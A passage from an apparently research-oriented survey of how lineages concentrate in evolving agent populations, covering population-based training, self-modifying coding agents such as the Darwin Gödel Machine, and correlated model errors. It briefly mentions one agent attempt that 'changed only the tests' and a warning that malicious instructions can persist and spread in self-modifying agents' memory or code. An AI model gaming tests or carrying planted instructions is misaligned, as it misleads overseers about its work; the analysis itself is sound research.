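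Several large branches survived for a long time in both trees, whereas a single lineage that always held the top ranks would have taken over in about eight rounds. Jaderberg and colleagues take this as a sign that PBT explored several promising solutions before settling on one. Noisy scores may also have caused the lead to shift between lineages.

A takeover in PBT doesn't show that only one lineage improved, because the other lineages were also learning until the program overwrote them. The founders are untrained networks with similar scores, so when the gain is split over a whole run, the replacement part is close to zero and the improvement part all goes to the one founder that still has descendants. An analyst has to split the gain round by round to see what copying contributes.

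On 15 levels of DeepMind Lab, a set of 3D environments, the best of 40 agents trained independently reached 93% of human performance on average, while the best of 40 trained with population-based training (PBT) reached 106%. Lineages could therefore achieve most of that performance without copying.

PBT is less reliable in small populations, where greedy copying can leave too little variety to escape a poor solution. It scored below independent training on two of four Atari games with 10 agents, but scored higher on all four with 80.

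### Selecting less often

PBT judges agents by their recent scores, which can be a poor guide to how well they will eventually do. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this can stop a population from improving. In *diversity collapse*, repeated copying of the top agents leaves the population with too little variety. In *hyperparameter collapse*, settings such as the learning rate drift to values that help only in the short term. Lowering the learning rate often raises an agent's score quickly, because the agent fine-tunes what it already does, but it also makes the agent less able to find a better approach. Agents with higher rates then fall behind and PBT overwrites them, so the population's learning rates drop further.

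MF-PBT divides 32 agents into four groups of eight. Selection happens every million training steps in one group, and every 10, 25 and 50 million in the others. In each group, copies of the top quarter replace the bottom quarter, as in PBT. Better agents from other groups can replace those in the third quarter. The program always copies the better agent's weights, but it copies the hyperparameters only if that agent comes from a slower group, so that a collapsed learning rate can't spread from a faster group to a slower one.

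The table gives the best agent's reward after a billion steps on five simulated movement tasks. Each figure is an interquartile mean over seven runs, which excludes the highest and lowest quarters of the results. Without copying, each agent kept one randomly chosen set of hyperparameters.

| Task | No copying | PBT | MF-PBT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 17,713 | 16,171 | 23,793 |
| Hopper | 2,498 | 2,519 | 2,819 |
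| Ant | 9,050 | 7,900 | 9,654 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,503 | 5,143 | 5,837 |
| Walker2D | 7,005 | 3,870 | 9,545 |

On four of the five tasks, population-based training (PBT) ended behind agents that never copied one another. On Walker2D, PBT led 3,822 to 3,309 after 50 million steps but barely improved over the next 950 million.

To separate the two kinds of collapse, Doulazmi and colleagues gave every agent the same fixed hyperparameters, so that PBT could only copy weights. PBT still did worse than no copying on some tasks, which they attribute to lost diversity. It did better than no copying on HalfCheetah and Walker2D, so copying a lucky agent can also help.

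However, they inferred the loss of diversity from scores and did not count surviving founders. They traced only the best agent's ancestors. On Humanoid, that line passed through fast groups early, then slow ones, then fast ones again at the end.

The number of rounds gives a rough idea of how many founders' lineages could survive. Ordinary PBT with 32 agents went through 1,000 rounds, and with random rankings one lineage would take over after about 84. Selecting every 50 million steps leaves only 20 rounds, after which drift would leave lineages from about four founders. Most of the PBT runs with slower selection beat no copying, which fits the idea that ordinary PBT concentrates too early. But slower selection also gives agents longer to learn before each selection, so it is unclear from these results how much of the benefit comes from keeping more lineages.

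Keeping lineages apart was not enough either. Four groups with different selection rates but no migration did worse than MF-PBT.

### Population-based training of language models

Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026), in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, applied PBT to eight copies of a language model as they trained by reinforcement learning on reasoning problems and tasks that require software tools. Because validation scores were noisy, PBT replaced a copy only if it was in the bottom quarter and trailed the best copy by more than 5% of the best score and by more than one standard deviation of the population's scores. Copies in the bottom quarter with smaller gaps usually kept their weights and changed only their hyperparameters.

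A replaced learner copies either one of the current leaders or a stored checkpoint that scored at least as well as the current best. A lineage with no living members can therefore return, which is impossible in ordinary PBT. This rule may also favour old checkpoints that scored well by luck.

The next table compares this method with eight independent learners on an equal training budget. All figures are test scores in percent, averaged over the last fifth of training. The "chosen" learner is the one with the best validation score.

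| Test | Independent, mean | Independent, chosen | Population, mean | Population, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enigmata puzzles, well-tuned start | 75.4 | 78.0 | 77.6 | 78.1 |
| Enigmata puzzles, poor starting settings | 40.9 | 45.9 | 76.4 | 76.7 |
| Nemotron reasoning tasks | 49.3 | 56.8 | 60.6 | 62.0 |
| AppWorld tool use, harder tasks | 56.8 | 68.4 | 63.2 | 64.2 |

With well-tuned settings, the mean score on the puzzles rose by 2.2 points, while the chosen learner's score barely changed. Copying one good learner over the weaker ones could have produced nearly all of that rise. On the harder AppWorld tasks, the mean rose by 6.4 points, but the chosen learner scored 4.1 points lower than the one from independent training, so independent training would have been the better choice for deploying a single model.

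The results in the other two rows reflect more than replacement. On Nemotron, the population's mean was 3.8 points higher than even the chosen independent learner's score. With poor starting settings, the independent learners improved at first and then got much worse. A version that copied learners but never changed their hyperparameters still reached a mean of 70.1%, so most of the benefit came from restarting failing learners from better ones.

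The ancestry plots follow only the line leading to the best checkpoint or the best configuration, so they don't show how concentrated these populations were. Xu and colleagues do report 82 replacements on the puzzles with eight learners and 180 with sixteen. Under the Moran model, drift would produce a takeover in about 80% of runs with eight learners and 40% of runs with sixteen. The real figures could be lower, since stored checkpoints can bring back lost lineages.

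In a version of the Nemotron experiment with a larger model, scores were more alike with the population than with independent training. The standard deviation between learners was 0.6 points, compared with 3.4. We would expect close relatives to score alike, but similar scores don't prove a takeover. The hyperparameters stayed more varied. At the end of the puzzle run with poor starting settings, six learners used one training algorithm and two used another.

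### When success depends on the other agents

Copying rules determine how fast a lineage can grow, but whether it keeps growing also depends on how its success changes as it becomes more common. The *replicator equation* describes this for a large population:

p′ = p × f / f̄

Here p is a lineage's share of the population in one generation, and p′ is its share in the next. Its fitness f is the average number of offspring per member, and f̄ is the average fitness of the whole population. A lineage's share grows when its fitness is above average. The equation ignores drift and assumes that offspring are exact copies.

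Suppose a lineage makes up 5% of the population and has a constant 5% fitness advantage over all the others. Its odds, meaning its share divided by everyone else's, start at 1/19 and grow by a factor of 1.05 each generation. A 90% share means odds of 9, which is 171 times the starting value, so the lineage reaches it after ln 171 / ln 1.05, or about 105, generations. It takes about 60 of those generations to reach half the population. With constant fitness, the fittest lineage always takes over, and a smaller advantage only delays this.

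This is no longer true if fitness depends on the opponents an agent meets. In rock-paper-scissors, let each lineage's fitness be 1 plus a tenth of the difference between its chances of winning and losing against a random member of the population:

| Lineage | Share now | Fitness | Share in the next generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 50% | 0.99 | 49.5% |
| Paper | 30% | 1.03 | 30.9% |
| Scissors | 20% | 0.98 | 19.6% |

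When rock, paper and scissors lineages compete, the largest lineage is already shrinking. Paper grows at rock's expense until it is common enough for scissors to spread, and the growth of scissors later helps rock. If reproduction is continuous, the product of the three lineages' shares stays constant, so none of them can reach zero and the population cycles indefinitely.

In a rock-paper-scissors cycle with separate generations, the swings in each lineage's share of the population slowly widen. In a finite population, one lineage will eventually die out. If rock dies out, scissors takes over, because its only remaining opponent is paper, which it beats. If a lineage gains more from a win than it loses from a defeat, the swings shrink instead and each lineage settles at a third of the population.

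Measuring such a population several times over at least one full cycle would keep an analyst from mistaking a lineage's temporary share of, for example, 70% for a takeover. Lineage shares are also a poor guide to progress here, since the agents can replace one another endlessly without any of them improving.

### League training

When payoffs are cyclic, an agent that trains only against its latest version may forget how to beat an older strategy. DeepMind's AlphaStar, a program that reached grandmaster level in the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019, avoided this with *league training*, which deliberately keeps a varied set of opponents.

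The league had three kinds of learner. Main agents had to play well against everyone. Main exploiters looked for weaknesses in the current main agents, and league exploiters looked for weaknesses in the league as a whole. The system regularly saved frozen copies of all three as future opponents. When a main exploiter could reliably beat the main agents, or ran out of time, the system reset it to a model trained on human games, so it kept looking for new weaknesses.

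The main agents also played difficult opponents more often. For example, an opponent's chance of selection could be proportional to (1 − win rate)². If an agent beats one opponent 90% of the time and another 40%, the weights are 0.01 and 0.36, so it plays the second 36 times as often. A rare strategy therefore keeps its influence as long as it still wins.

In PBT, an agent that stops producing copies soon disappears, but in a league it can remain useful as an opponent without having any descendants. The league's frozen agents are therefore more like an archive than a living population. Their lineage shares would depend heavily on how often the system saved each kind of learner, and would be a poor guide to which lineages were still improving. The league preserves varied behaviour by assigning roles and storing opponents, so it can do this even if few founding lineages survive.

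### When success brings more success

Under population-based training (PBT), a lineage that scores well gets more copies. Each copy trains on its own experience, so the lineage gets more computing time and more chances to discover something useful. Jaderberg and colleagues see this as a benefit, because one agent's lucky exploration helps the whole population. But it can also make a lineage's advantage grow with its size.

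Suppose two equally good lineages hold 55% and 45% of a population, and each has a fitness of 1 + 0.1p, where p is its share of the population. The larger one reaches 90% in about 54 generations, only because it started ahead. A newcomer with 5% of the population has to be about 9% better than an incumbent with 95% to gain share. Sharing experience should weaken this effect. Doulazmi and colleagues mention SEARL, a method in which the whole population learns from one store of experience, so a large lineage doesn't have more data than a small one.

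In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) built a population in which wealth determines which agents reproduce. All the agents use the same language model with different prompts, and most can do only part of a task. At each step, the agents that consider themselves relevant enter an auction with fixed bids, and the highest bidder acts. The winner pays its bid to the agent that acted before it, and any task reward goes to the agent acting when the reward arrives.

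For example, suppose a planner bids 2, an executor bids 5 and a verifier bids 6, and they earn a reward of 10 after acting in that order. The planner pays 2 to the system and receives 5 from the executor, for a profit of 3. The executor makes 1 and the verifier makes 4. All three lineages profit, although only the verifier receives the reward directly. An agent can therefore become rich by preparing work for others, which helps different roles coexist.

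Every agent also pays rent, and those that run out of money leave. Wealth leads to offspring, as in the arithmetic markets, but here only for the richest agent. Other new agents are corrected versions of the poorest or of bankrupt ones, so failing lineages can continue. If the population falls below a minimum size, the system creates variants of the original agents, which can bring back a lost lineage.

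Two further rules limit rich agents' advantage. A new agent bids slightly more than every competitor in its first auction, so the system tests it at least once. Bids also stay fixed as wealth grows. Qi and colleagues tried bids proportional to wealth, which would have let rich agents win more auctions, but fixed bids worked better.

In an experiment on designing computer chips, each agent's wealth was plotted for three of the 24 design problems. On one problem, a planner lineage reproduced twice and dominated the auctions, while a descendant of another lineage went bankrupt. On another, both descendants of a "historian", an agent that summarises earlier attempts, went bankrupt.

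A run on scientific questions shows stronger concentration. Over 40 training episodes, the descendants of one executor accounted for nine of the eleven successful episodes. Over five generations, the prompt in this lineage grew from four general instructions to eight specific checks, including some that separate verifiers used to do, so the lineage became less dependent on other roles. But the count of nine overstates the lineage's dominance if nearly every success required some executor. A fairer test would compare it with other executor lineages that had the same number of chances to act.

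These examples illustrate concentration but don't measure it. A wealth curve for a few agents is not a concentration index, and neither the curves nor the count of successes has a neutral baseline. Wealth also differs from lineage share, since a rich lineage may consist of a single agent.

Qi and colleagues also tested whether an agent with access to every tool would take over a population of specialists in financial research. The generalist's line expanded briefly around the eleventh and twelfth tasks, then shrank to a single agent. The lines that specialized in searching company filings and searching the web each grew to between five and eight agents. Qi and colleagues attribute this to the specialists' more precise prompts, since the generalist's prompt had accumulated broad instructions for many jobs. Because two different specialist lines grew, the result shows that wealth-based reproduction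 need not end in takeover, at least over 30 tasks.

### Takeover or coexistence

The design of a system affects how concentrated its lineages are likely to become:

| Design choice | Favours winner-take-most | Favours coexistence |
|---|---|---|
| How agents earn success | One score, the same for all | Different jobs, or rewards for beating common strategies |
| Who can be a parent | Only the top few | The best at each job, or the best in each group |
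| How often selection happens | After short training periods | After long training periods |
| Who learns from experience | Only the lineage that gathered it | The whole population |
| What happens to lost lineages | They never return | Stored or original agents can re-enter |

These conditions often conflict. *Economy of Minds* combines very narrow selection of successful parents with payments that support several roles, so the rules alone don't show which effect will be stronger.

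A developer can find out by testing whether each lineage grows when it is rare. For two lineages, A and B, this takes two sets of runs. In the first, A starts with 5% of the population and B with 95%. In the second, the shares are reversed. Averaged over enough runs to cancel out drift, there are four possible results:

| A grows when rare | B grows when rare | Expected outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | A takes over |
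| No | Yes | B takes over |
| Yes | Yes | Both persist |
| No | No | Whichever starts with a large enough lead takes over |

If one lineage has a constant 5% advantage, only that lineage grows when rare. If a lineage's fitness rises with its own share, as in the example with 55% and 45%, neither of two equal lineages grows when rare. If two lineages specialize in different jobs, and each earns more when few others do its job, both grow when rare.

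Testing lineages in pairs can give the wrong answer about which ones persist when there are three or more. In a rock-paper-scissors population, rock always takes over from scissors when paper is absent, yet all three can persist together. If the pairwise results are circular like this, the developer has to run the whole population, starting each lineage in turn at a low share, and follow it for several cycles.

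## Evidence from self-modifying agents and families of language models

Some coding agents can rewrite their own software. An agent's *harness* is everything around its language model: the prompts, the tools and the code that controls the order of work. In the systems described here, the harness changes while the model's weights stay fixed. Each child starts as a copy of one parent's harness, so a run produces a family tree.

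These trees are small, often with only 20 to 80 agents, and usually grow from a single starting agent. The useful measurements are therefore about branches: how often the same agent becomes a parent, and how many agents contributed to the best one.

### How an agent rewrites itself

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with a simple agent that had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting whole files. Each new agent comes about in five steps:

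1. The system picks a parent from its archive.
2. A separate language model reads the log of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent writes this improvement into a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts ten coding tasks, which show whether it can still edit code.
5. If it can, it enters the archive and takes more tests. Otherwise the system discards it.

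After 80 of these iterations, the best agent solved 50% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20%. Some of the improvements were simple, such as replacing one piece of text instead of a whole file, or making several attempts and choosing the best. Only 51% of the new agents could still edit code, so nearly half the branches ended immediately.

The archive never deletes an agent, and any agent in it with an imperfect score can become a parent. One branch can still produce most of the new agents, depending on how the system chooses parents.

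### Three ways to choose a parent

The Darwin Gödel Machine picks parents at random, with a probability proportional to this weight:

weight = 1/(1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + number of working children)

The first factor favours high scores and the second favours agents with few children. A childless agent that scores 50% has a weight of 0.5, about ten times that of one that scores 20%. Once the better agent has nine working children, its weight falls to 0.05, and the two are almost equally likely to be chosen.

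This penalty spreads births among agents, but it doesn't protect small lineages. Suppose the 50% agent has three working children that also score 50% and have no children yet. The family's combined weight is 0.125 + 3 × 0.5, or about 1.6, compared with 0.5 for a single childless agent with the same score. Large families of good agents therefore still tend to grow faster.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine instead judges an agent by its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) describes the rule. The system adds up the tests that each clade has passed and failed, draws a random number for each agent from a Beta distribution based on its clade's totals, and modifies the agent with the highest draw. The distribution is narrow for clades with many results and wide for clades with few.

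Suppose one clade has passed 30 of 60 tests and another has passed 3 of 4. At the simplest setting, the second clade gets the higher draw about 80% of the time. If its early success was luck, further failures soon lower its chances. A small clade can therefore get a trial without matching a large one's record, but a clade that keeps doing well will receive more and more births. Its success also counts towards all its ancestors, so an agent with a mediocre score can still be chosen often as a parent.

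Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Evolving Agents*, choose two parents at a time using

selection score = success rate × √novelty

Novelty measures how much an agent's set of solved tasks differs from those of the four agents most similar to it. An agent that solves 50% of tasks and has a novelty of 0.04 gets a selection score of 0.10, while one that solves 40% and has a novelty of 0.09 gets 0.12 and ranks higher. Near-copies reduce one another's novelty, so this rule lowers the scores of agents in a crowded lineage when they solve the same tasks. But selection involves no random draw and no penalty for having children, so the same agent can be chosen repeatedly as long as it stays in the top two.

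Zhang and colleagues also tested a greedy version that always modified the best agent, which concentrates parenthood as much as possible. It reached 39.7% on SWE-bench and 30.0% on Polyglot, a set of coding tasks in six languages, while the normal version reached 50.0% and 38.0%. This suggests that keeping weaker branches open helps, but the Polyglot figures come from 50 tasks, so the difference there is only four tasks. Three runs of the normal version on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, which makes luck a less likely explanation. Repeating the SWE-bench experiment is expensive because one run cost about $22,000.

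A third version kept only the newest working agent and reached 23.0% on SWE-bench. This limited it to one branch, but also left it unable to return to an earlier agent after a bad change, so its low score doesn't isolate the effect of concentration.

### How many agents contributed to the best one

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, each agent has one parent, so the best agent's ancestry is a single line. In the SWE-bench run, two agents on this line, from iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. A system that kept only improvements would have ended the line at iteration 4. Zhang and colleagues also highlight agent 24, whose changes led to what they call an explosion of further innovations. A large part of the tree therefore grew from one agent, although the run allowed many separate branches.

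Weng and colleagues counted ancestors in their own run of the Darwin Gödel Machine's method. The best agent had nine, or 15% of the 60 agents that the run produced. If every agent's parent were a random earlier agent, the expected number of ancestors for the nth new agent would be

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n

For the 60th agent, this is 4.7, so a line of nine is unusually long for random choice. We would expect a long line if good agents are more likely to be parents and changes build on one another. But most agents would be off the winning line even without selection, so the 15% figure alone isn't evidence of strong concentration.

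The best agent from Group-Evolving Agents had 17 ancestors, 28% of its population. This count includes agents that contributed experience as well as those that passed on code. The two parents in a pair share their past changes and a log of a task each failed, and then each modifies its own code. Having two parents per child can nearly double the number of ancestors even if the second parent contributes nothing useful, so a higher count doesn't by itself show that more branches mattered.

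The tools in the agents' code are better evidence. Weng and colleagues identified nine important tool features, such as checking a patch before submission. The best agent from Group-Evolving Agents had eight of them, five of which came from different parent agents. The best agent from the Darwin Gödel Machine had only five. The other four had appeared in other branches of its tree, but a single line of descent couldn't combine them with the five it had.

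Group-Evolving Agents reached 71.0% on SWE-bench, compared with 56.7% for the Darwin Gödel Machine's method. Both runs switched from Claude Haiku 4.5 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the last third of their iterations. The starting agent scored 20% with Haiku 4.5 and 36% with Sonnet 4.5, so about 16 of the 51 points that Group-Evolving Agents gained probably came from the new model. The switch doesn't favour either method, but it makes branches that appear after it look better than they are.

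The Mendel Gödel Machine also passes ideas between branches. It extends the Huxley-Gödel Machine with two new ways of planning a change. The first compares an agent's attempts at several tasks to separate recurring weaknesses from one-off failures. The second, *cross-lineage hybridization*, compares two agents from different lineages on the same task. The weaker agent sees the other's attempt and writes its own version of whatever seems to have helped. The system then records the child under the lineage that supplied the code, so a measurement based only on the tree would fully credit that lineage for an idea that came partly from another.

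With this method, Liu and colleagues raised a small open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, from 50.8% to 93.3% on Polyglot. They also prove, in a simplified model where a task succeeds only if several components all work, that comparing agents makes a successful repair more likely. A failure could be due to any of the components, but if another agent succeeds at the task, the difference between the two agents narrows down the cause. The proof assumes that the comparison is informative. In a population of near-copies, the second agent will often have the same fault, so concentration could make this kind of learning less effective.

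### Population-Centered Evolution

The most detailed published record of individual agents' scores comes from Population-Centered Evolution (PCE), which Yan and colleagues compared with their own runs of Group-Evolving Agents (GEA). PCE uses GEA's rule for choosing parents but gives the system different information for planning modifications. A language model compares all available attempts at one task across the population, then writes a short summary with the number of successes and failures, a possible explanation, and up to three files to inspect.

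On one SWE-bench task, for example, the population had made 17 attempts: 6 solved the task, 10 submitted nothing, and one changed only the tests. The summary pointed to the code that ends an attempt, which did not check whether the agent had produced a patch. The next child added this check and a limited number of repair attempts.

Yan and colleagues ran each method twice on SWE-bench and three times on Polyglot. Each run lasted ten generations with two children per generation, and they scored the children on 60 tasks. One Polyglot run of each method continued for another ten generations, but the next table leaves out the extra ten.

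| | SWE-bench, GEA | SWE-bench, PCE | Polyglot, GEA | Polyglot, PCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved by the best agent in each run | 43, 41 | 45, 45 | 54, 51, 49 | 60, 59, 60 |
| Mean population coverage | 84.2% | 85.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Mean coverage gap, in points | 14.2 | 10.0 | 14.4 | 0.6 |
| Chosen agent's average over five retests (one run) | 66.3% | 70.3% | 92.0% | 96.0% |

The PCE and GEA populations collectively solved about the same number of tasks, but PCE's best agent solved more of them by itself. On SWE-bench, the best agent solved six fewer tasks than its whole population in both PCE runs, compared with nine and eight fewer in the GEA runs.

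On Polyglot, much of the gap between GEA's best agent and its population seems to be luck. In the main run, the best agent solved 54 tasks when first tested, six fewer than the population as a whole. Over five retests, it solved each of the 60 tasks at least once, so the other agents may have supplied extra attempts more than extra skills. PCE's agent was still more reliable. It solved 88% of the tasks in all five retests, compared with 85% for GEA's, and had a higher average.

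Yan and colleagues also report a *consolidation rate*, the share of tasks a child solves out of those that both its parents failed but some other agent had already solved. On Polyglot, the rate was 73% for PCE and 45% for GEA, and every PCE run scored higher than every GEA run. On SWE-bench, the averages were close (36% and 33%) and the runs overlapped. Yan and colleagues interpret a high rate as evidence that successes spread between agents. But a child that is better at coding in general will also solve more of these tasks, even if it learned nothing from the agents that solved them first.

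The individual scores in the main Polyglot runs show how an average can hide concentrated gains. In one run, the 20 PCE children solved an average of 48.9 tasks and the 20 GEA children 47.6. But eight of the PCE children solved between 57 and 60 tasks, while the other twelve solved between 34 and 49, and no GEA child solved more than 54. In the other two runs, most PCE children did well, with medians of about 56 tasks compared with 43 and 40.5 for GEA.

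### One parent for most later children

Yan and colleagues traced the best Polyglot agents to the parents whose code they inherited. They counted an agent as a parent if it supplied a child's code or additional records. The long runs cover all twenty generations.

| Run | Tasks solved by the parent | Later children it helped produce | Tasks solved by its best child |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCE, first | 58 | 4 of 14 | 60 |
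| PCE, second | 42 | 16 of 16 | 59 |
| PCE, third (long) | 43 | 30 of 36 | 60 |
| GEA, first | 50 | 14 of 16 | 54 |
| GEA, second | 46 | 4 of 6 | 51 |
| GEA, third (long) | 44 | 4 of 14 | 55 |

In the second and third PCE runs and the first GEA run, the reused parent came from generation 1, which is the second pair of children because numbering starts at 0. If parents were chosen at random, such an agent would on average help produce about 3 of the next 16 children, or 5 of the next 36. Chance therefore can't explain the concentration in these runs.

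These figures overstate how much code came from one agent. Each generation has two different parents, and each parent passes its code to one child and supplies records for the other. In the second PCE run, the reused agent therefore passed its code directly to eight of the 16 later children. The effective number of code parents for those 16 births is between 2 and 3.6, depending on how often the system reused the other parents.

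The novelty rule may explain why an agent solving 42 tasks remained a favourite parent when others solved 58. Suppose a cluster of agents each solve 58 of 60 tasks, and any two of them have 57 in common. Their novelty is so low that each gets a selection score of about 0.13. An agent that solves only 42 tasks, all of which the others also solve, gets about 0.27 if its closest neighbours are in that cluster. Near the test's ceiling, the rule can therefore favour an agent because it fails tasks that the others solve, so births can concentrate on a less capable agent.

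The first GEA run relied on one parent almost as heavily as PCE did, but its best agent solved only 54 tasks, so reuse alone doesn't explain PCE's advantage. Yan and colleagues attribute the difference to better planning of each change. In the first ten generations of each method's three runs, PCE's largest improvements from parent to child were 17, 19 and 18 tasks, compared with 6, 6 and 8 for GEA. The parents of those three PCE children solved 42, 37 and 41 tasks, all below the population's median at the time. On five retests, the chosen agents' scores had a standard deviation of only about two tasks, so improvements this large are unlikely to be luck.

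### What two or three runs can show

On both benchmarks, every PCE run had a smaller coverage gap than every GEA run. If the method made no difference, this would happen by chance 1 time in 6 on SWE-bench, with two runs per method, 1 time in 20 on Polyglot, with three runs per method, and about 1 time in 120 on both. PCE therefore probably reduces the gap, but the SWE-bench runs alone would be weak evidence.

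The size of the benefit is less certain. Yan and colleagues tested only the main run's chosen agents on tasks that hadn't guided their evolution. On 140 such SWE-bench tasks, PCE's agent solved 102 and GEA's solved 98, a difference that could easily be chance. The difference was clearer on 165 new Polyglot tasks, where PCE's agent solved 160 and GEA's solved 149.

Several partial versions of PCE were also tested on Polyglot. By generation 2, the versions that received a comparison of the whole population had best scores of at least 95%, while the others had best scores of 85% or below. The lower-scoring group included a version that received a separate summary of each agent's attempt, which suggests that the comparison matters more than the amount of information. Each version was run only once, so the reliability of this pattern is unknown.

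The runs are even weaker evidence of how often one parent dominates. One parent dominated in two of three PCE runs and one of three GEA runs, but three runs per method are too few to estimate the rate reliably. All six runs also used the same parent-selection rule and starting agent. They show that this setup can concentrate births heavily, but the pattern may not hold for self-modifying agents in general.

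### Short lines and dead branches

There is a larger set of runs for systems that evolve programs instead of agents. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* analyses 121 runs from four systems, with five language models and 16 tasks. Each run lasted 100 iterations, and the runs produced 10,672 different programs in total. The dataset includes every program's code, score and parent, which made it possible to trace each run's best program back to the start of the run.

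The study discusses *lineage utilization*, or how much of a run contributed to the final result, but doesn't define a single index for it. It reports that the winning lineage had a median depth of 4 on competitive programming problems and 6 on mathematical ones. A typical run produced about 100 programs, so roughly 5% of them were in the winning lineage.

However, choosing parents at random would produce lines of about the same length. The median run found its best program about halfway through on the programming problems and three-quarters of the way through on the mathematical ones. With random parents, the expected depth at those points would be 4.5 and 4.9. The comparison is rough because the four systems choose and keep programs differently, but it means that a short winning line isn't evidence of strong selection or of an unusually wasteful search.

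A dead branch can also be useful, because it may show that an approach doesn't work or serve as an example in the prompt for a later program.

Short lineages can still make a large difference. In the second and third PCE runs, the best agents were at most three changes away from the starting agent. Yang and Shi also compared inheritance with restarting from the original and showed that inheritance can help within a limited budget.

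But longer lineages don't necessarily accumulate improvements. In the median run, about 30% of the lines of code that the language model added were identical to lines that the same lineage had deleted earlier. These lines typically returned five iterations after they were deleted, and their share of added code rose over time in 118 of the 121 runs. In one program, the cooling rate, a setting that controls the program's search, changed from 0.99992 to 0.99988 and back. An ancestry log would record each of these changes as another generation.

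Score improvements also came disproportionately from a few types of change. Adjusting numerical settings was the most common type but not the most helpful. The odds of an improvement were 3.6 times as high for changes that added or removed an outside software library, and about 1.6 times as high for those that made the code more efficient or replaced a core part of the algorithm. These are correlations, and many changes belonged to several types.

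The researchers tested whether breakthroughs were repeatable by taking 36 programs, most of which had set a new best score in their run, and giving a language model each program's original prompt ten more times. The new programs were almost never identical to the original, and their median score was 76% of the original's. This suggests that some of the gain came from the ancestry and examples in the prompt, and some from chance. But the summary doesn't compare the new scores with the parent's. If the parent had already reached 76% of the original's score, the median new program would have reproduced none of the improvement.

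A lineage's success may also be specific to the tests used to score it. The study used private tests to rescore 30 results on programming problems. In nine of them, the score had risen on the public tests but fallen on the private ones. On one problem, two systems had both improved on the public tests, but on the private tests one gained 1,606 rating points and the other lost 1,610.

### Families of published models

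Published language models also form family trees, but their weights change and people choose the parents. On Hugging Face, developers can state which model theirs is based on. A base model's descendants may be fine-tuned versions, merged models or compressed copies that run on cheaper hardware. An analyst can count each base model's descendants and calculate shares and an effective number of families, just as for agents. The records are incomplete, as Wu and colleagues illustrated when they tried to infer ancestry from behaviour, and merged models need one of the rules for fractional descent.

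A base model's share of descendants measures how often developers chose to build on it. They may have chosen it because it has a permissive licence, fits on one graphics card or came out early. A widely used model also gains more guides and compatible software, which attract more users. A better model released last month may have almost no descendants yet.

The count also depends on what people upload. If someone publishes twenty compressed versions of one model, its family gains twenty members but no new ability. Download counts have a similar problem, because automated systems can fetch the same model many times.

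The best descendant's score is a misleading measure of a family's quality because larger families have more chances to produce a high score. Suppose two base models are equally good, and their descendants' scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of 1,000 descendants would score about 8 points higher, on average, than the best of 10. To compare the base models fairly, an analyst could draw equally large random samples of models of similar size and age from each family, then test each sampled descendant and its parent on the same new tasks.

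For agents built on these models, the score also depends on which harness is paired with which model. The best harness from Group-Evolving Agents raised the SWE-bench score from 36% to 71% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only from 23% to 31.5% with GPT-5.1. It would therefore be wrong to credit the whole gain to either the harness's lineage or the model's. An analyst can separate their contributions by testing the old and new harnesses with each model.

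## What concentration means for safety

Concentration becomes a safety problem when it makes agents fail together, spreads an unwanted trait, leaves a few dangerous agents that the population average doesn't reveal, or gives one lineage influence over later copying. One lineage can also fill a population without causing harm. There is experimental evidence for some of these risks, but others rest mostly on argument.

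### Inherited faults

Suppose 20 agents run a service that breaks down if 15 or more of them fail at once. Each founder has a 10% chance of carrying a defect that makes it fail on a certain kind of task, and all its descendants inherit the defect. The table shows what happens when such a task arrives.

| Ancestry of the 20 agents | Average number failing | Chance that any fail | Chance that 15 or more fail |
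|---|---|---|---|
| 20 lineages of one | 2 | 88% | 1 in 100 billion |
| Four lineages of five | 2 | 34% | 0.4% |
| One lineage of 15, five of one | 2 | 47% | 10% |
| One lineage of 20 | 2 | 10% | 10% |

The average failure rate is the same in every row, so a developer who tracked only that rate would miss the difference. Imperfect inheritance helps less than one might expect. If each agent in the lineage of 15 had a 10% chance of having lost the defect, the chance of a breakdown would still be 3.7%.

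Language models don't fail independently even when different companies build them. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, pairs agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. Across 349 models on another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

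Common origins explain part of this. On the larger leaderboard, agreement was about 7 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 8 points higher for models with the same base architecture. But more accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Some questions may have a tempting wrong option or a faulty answer key. Keeping several lineages therefore doesn't guarantee independent errors.

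Correlated errors weaken voting, a common safeguard. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. If their errors had been independent, 15 models that were each right only 75% of the time would have produced a correct majority on about 98% of questions.

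Agents in an evolving population are usually more alike than these models. In the arithmetic market, the agents shared one underlying model, so a fault in that model could have affected every agent, even with 20 surviving founders. A developer should therefore calculate the effective number of lineages separately for harnesses and for underlying models.

An attacker can also plant a fault. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) warn in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* that a malicious instruction can persist in a self-modifying agent's memory or code and spread from there, whereas it would disappear when an ordinary agent resets.

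### Monoculture without a fault

Relying on one source of decisions can do harm even when that source works as intended. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one person from the same applicants. Each firm ranks the applicants using either its own human reviewer or a more accurate algorithm, which gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked applicant still available.

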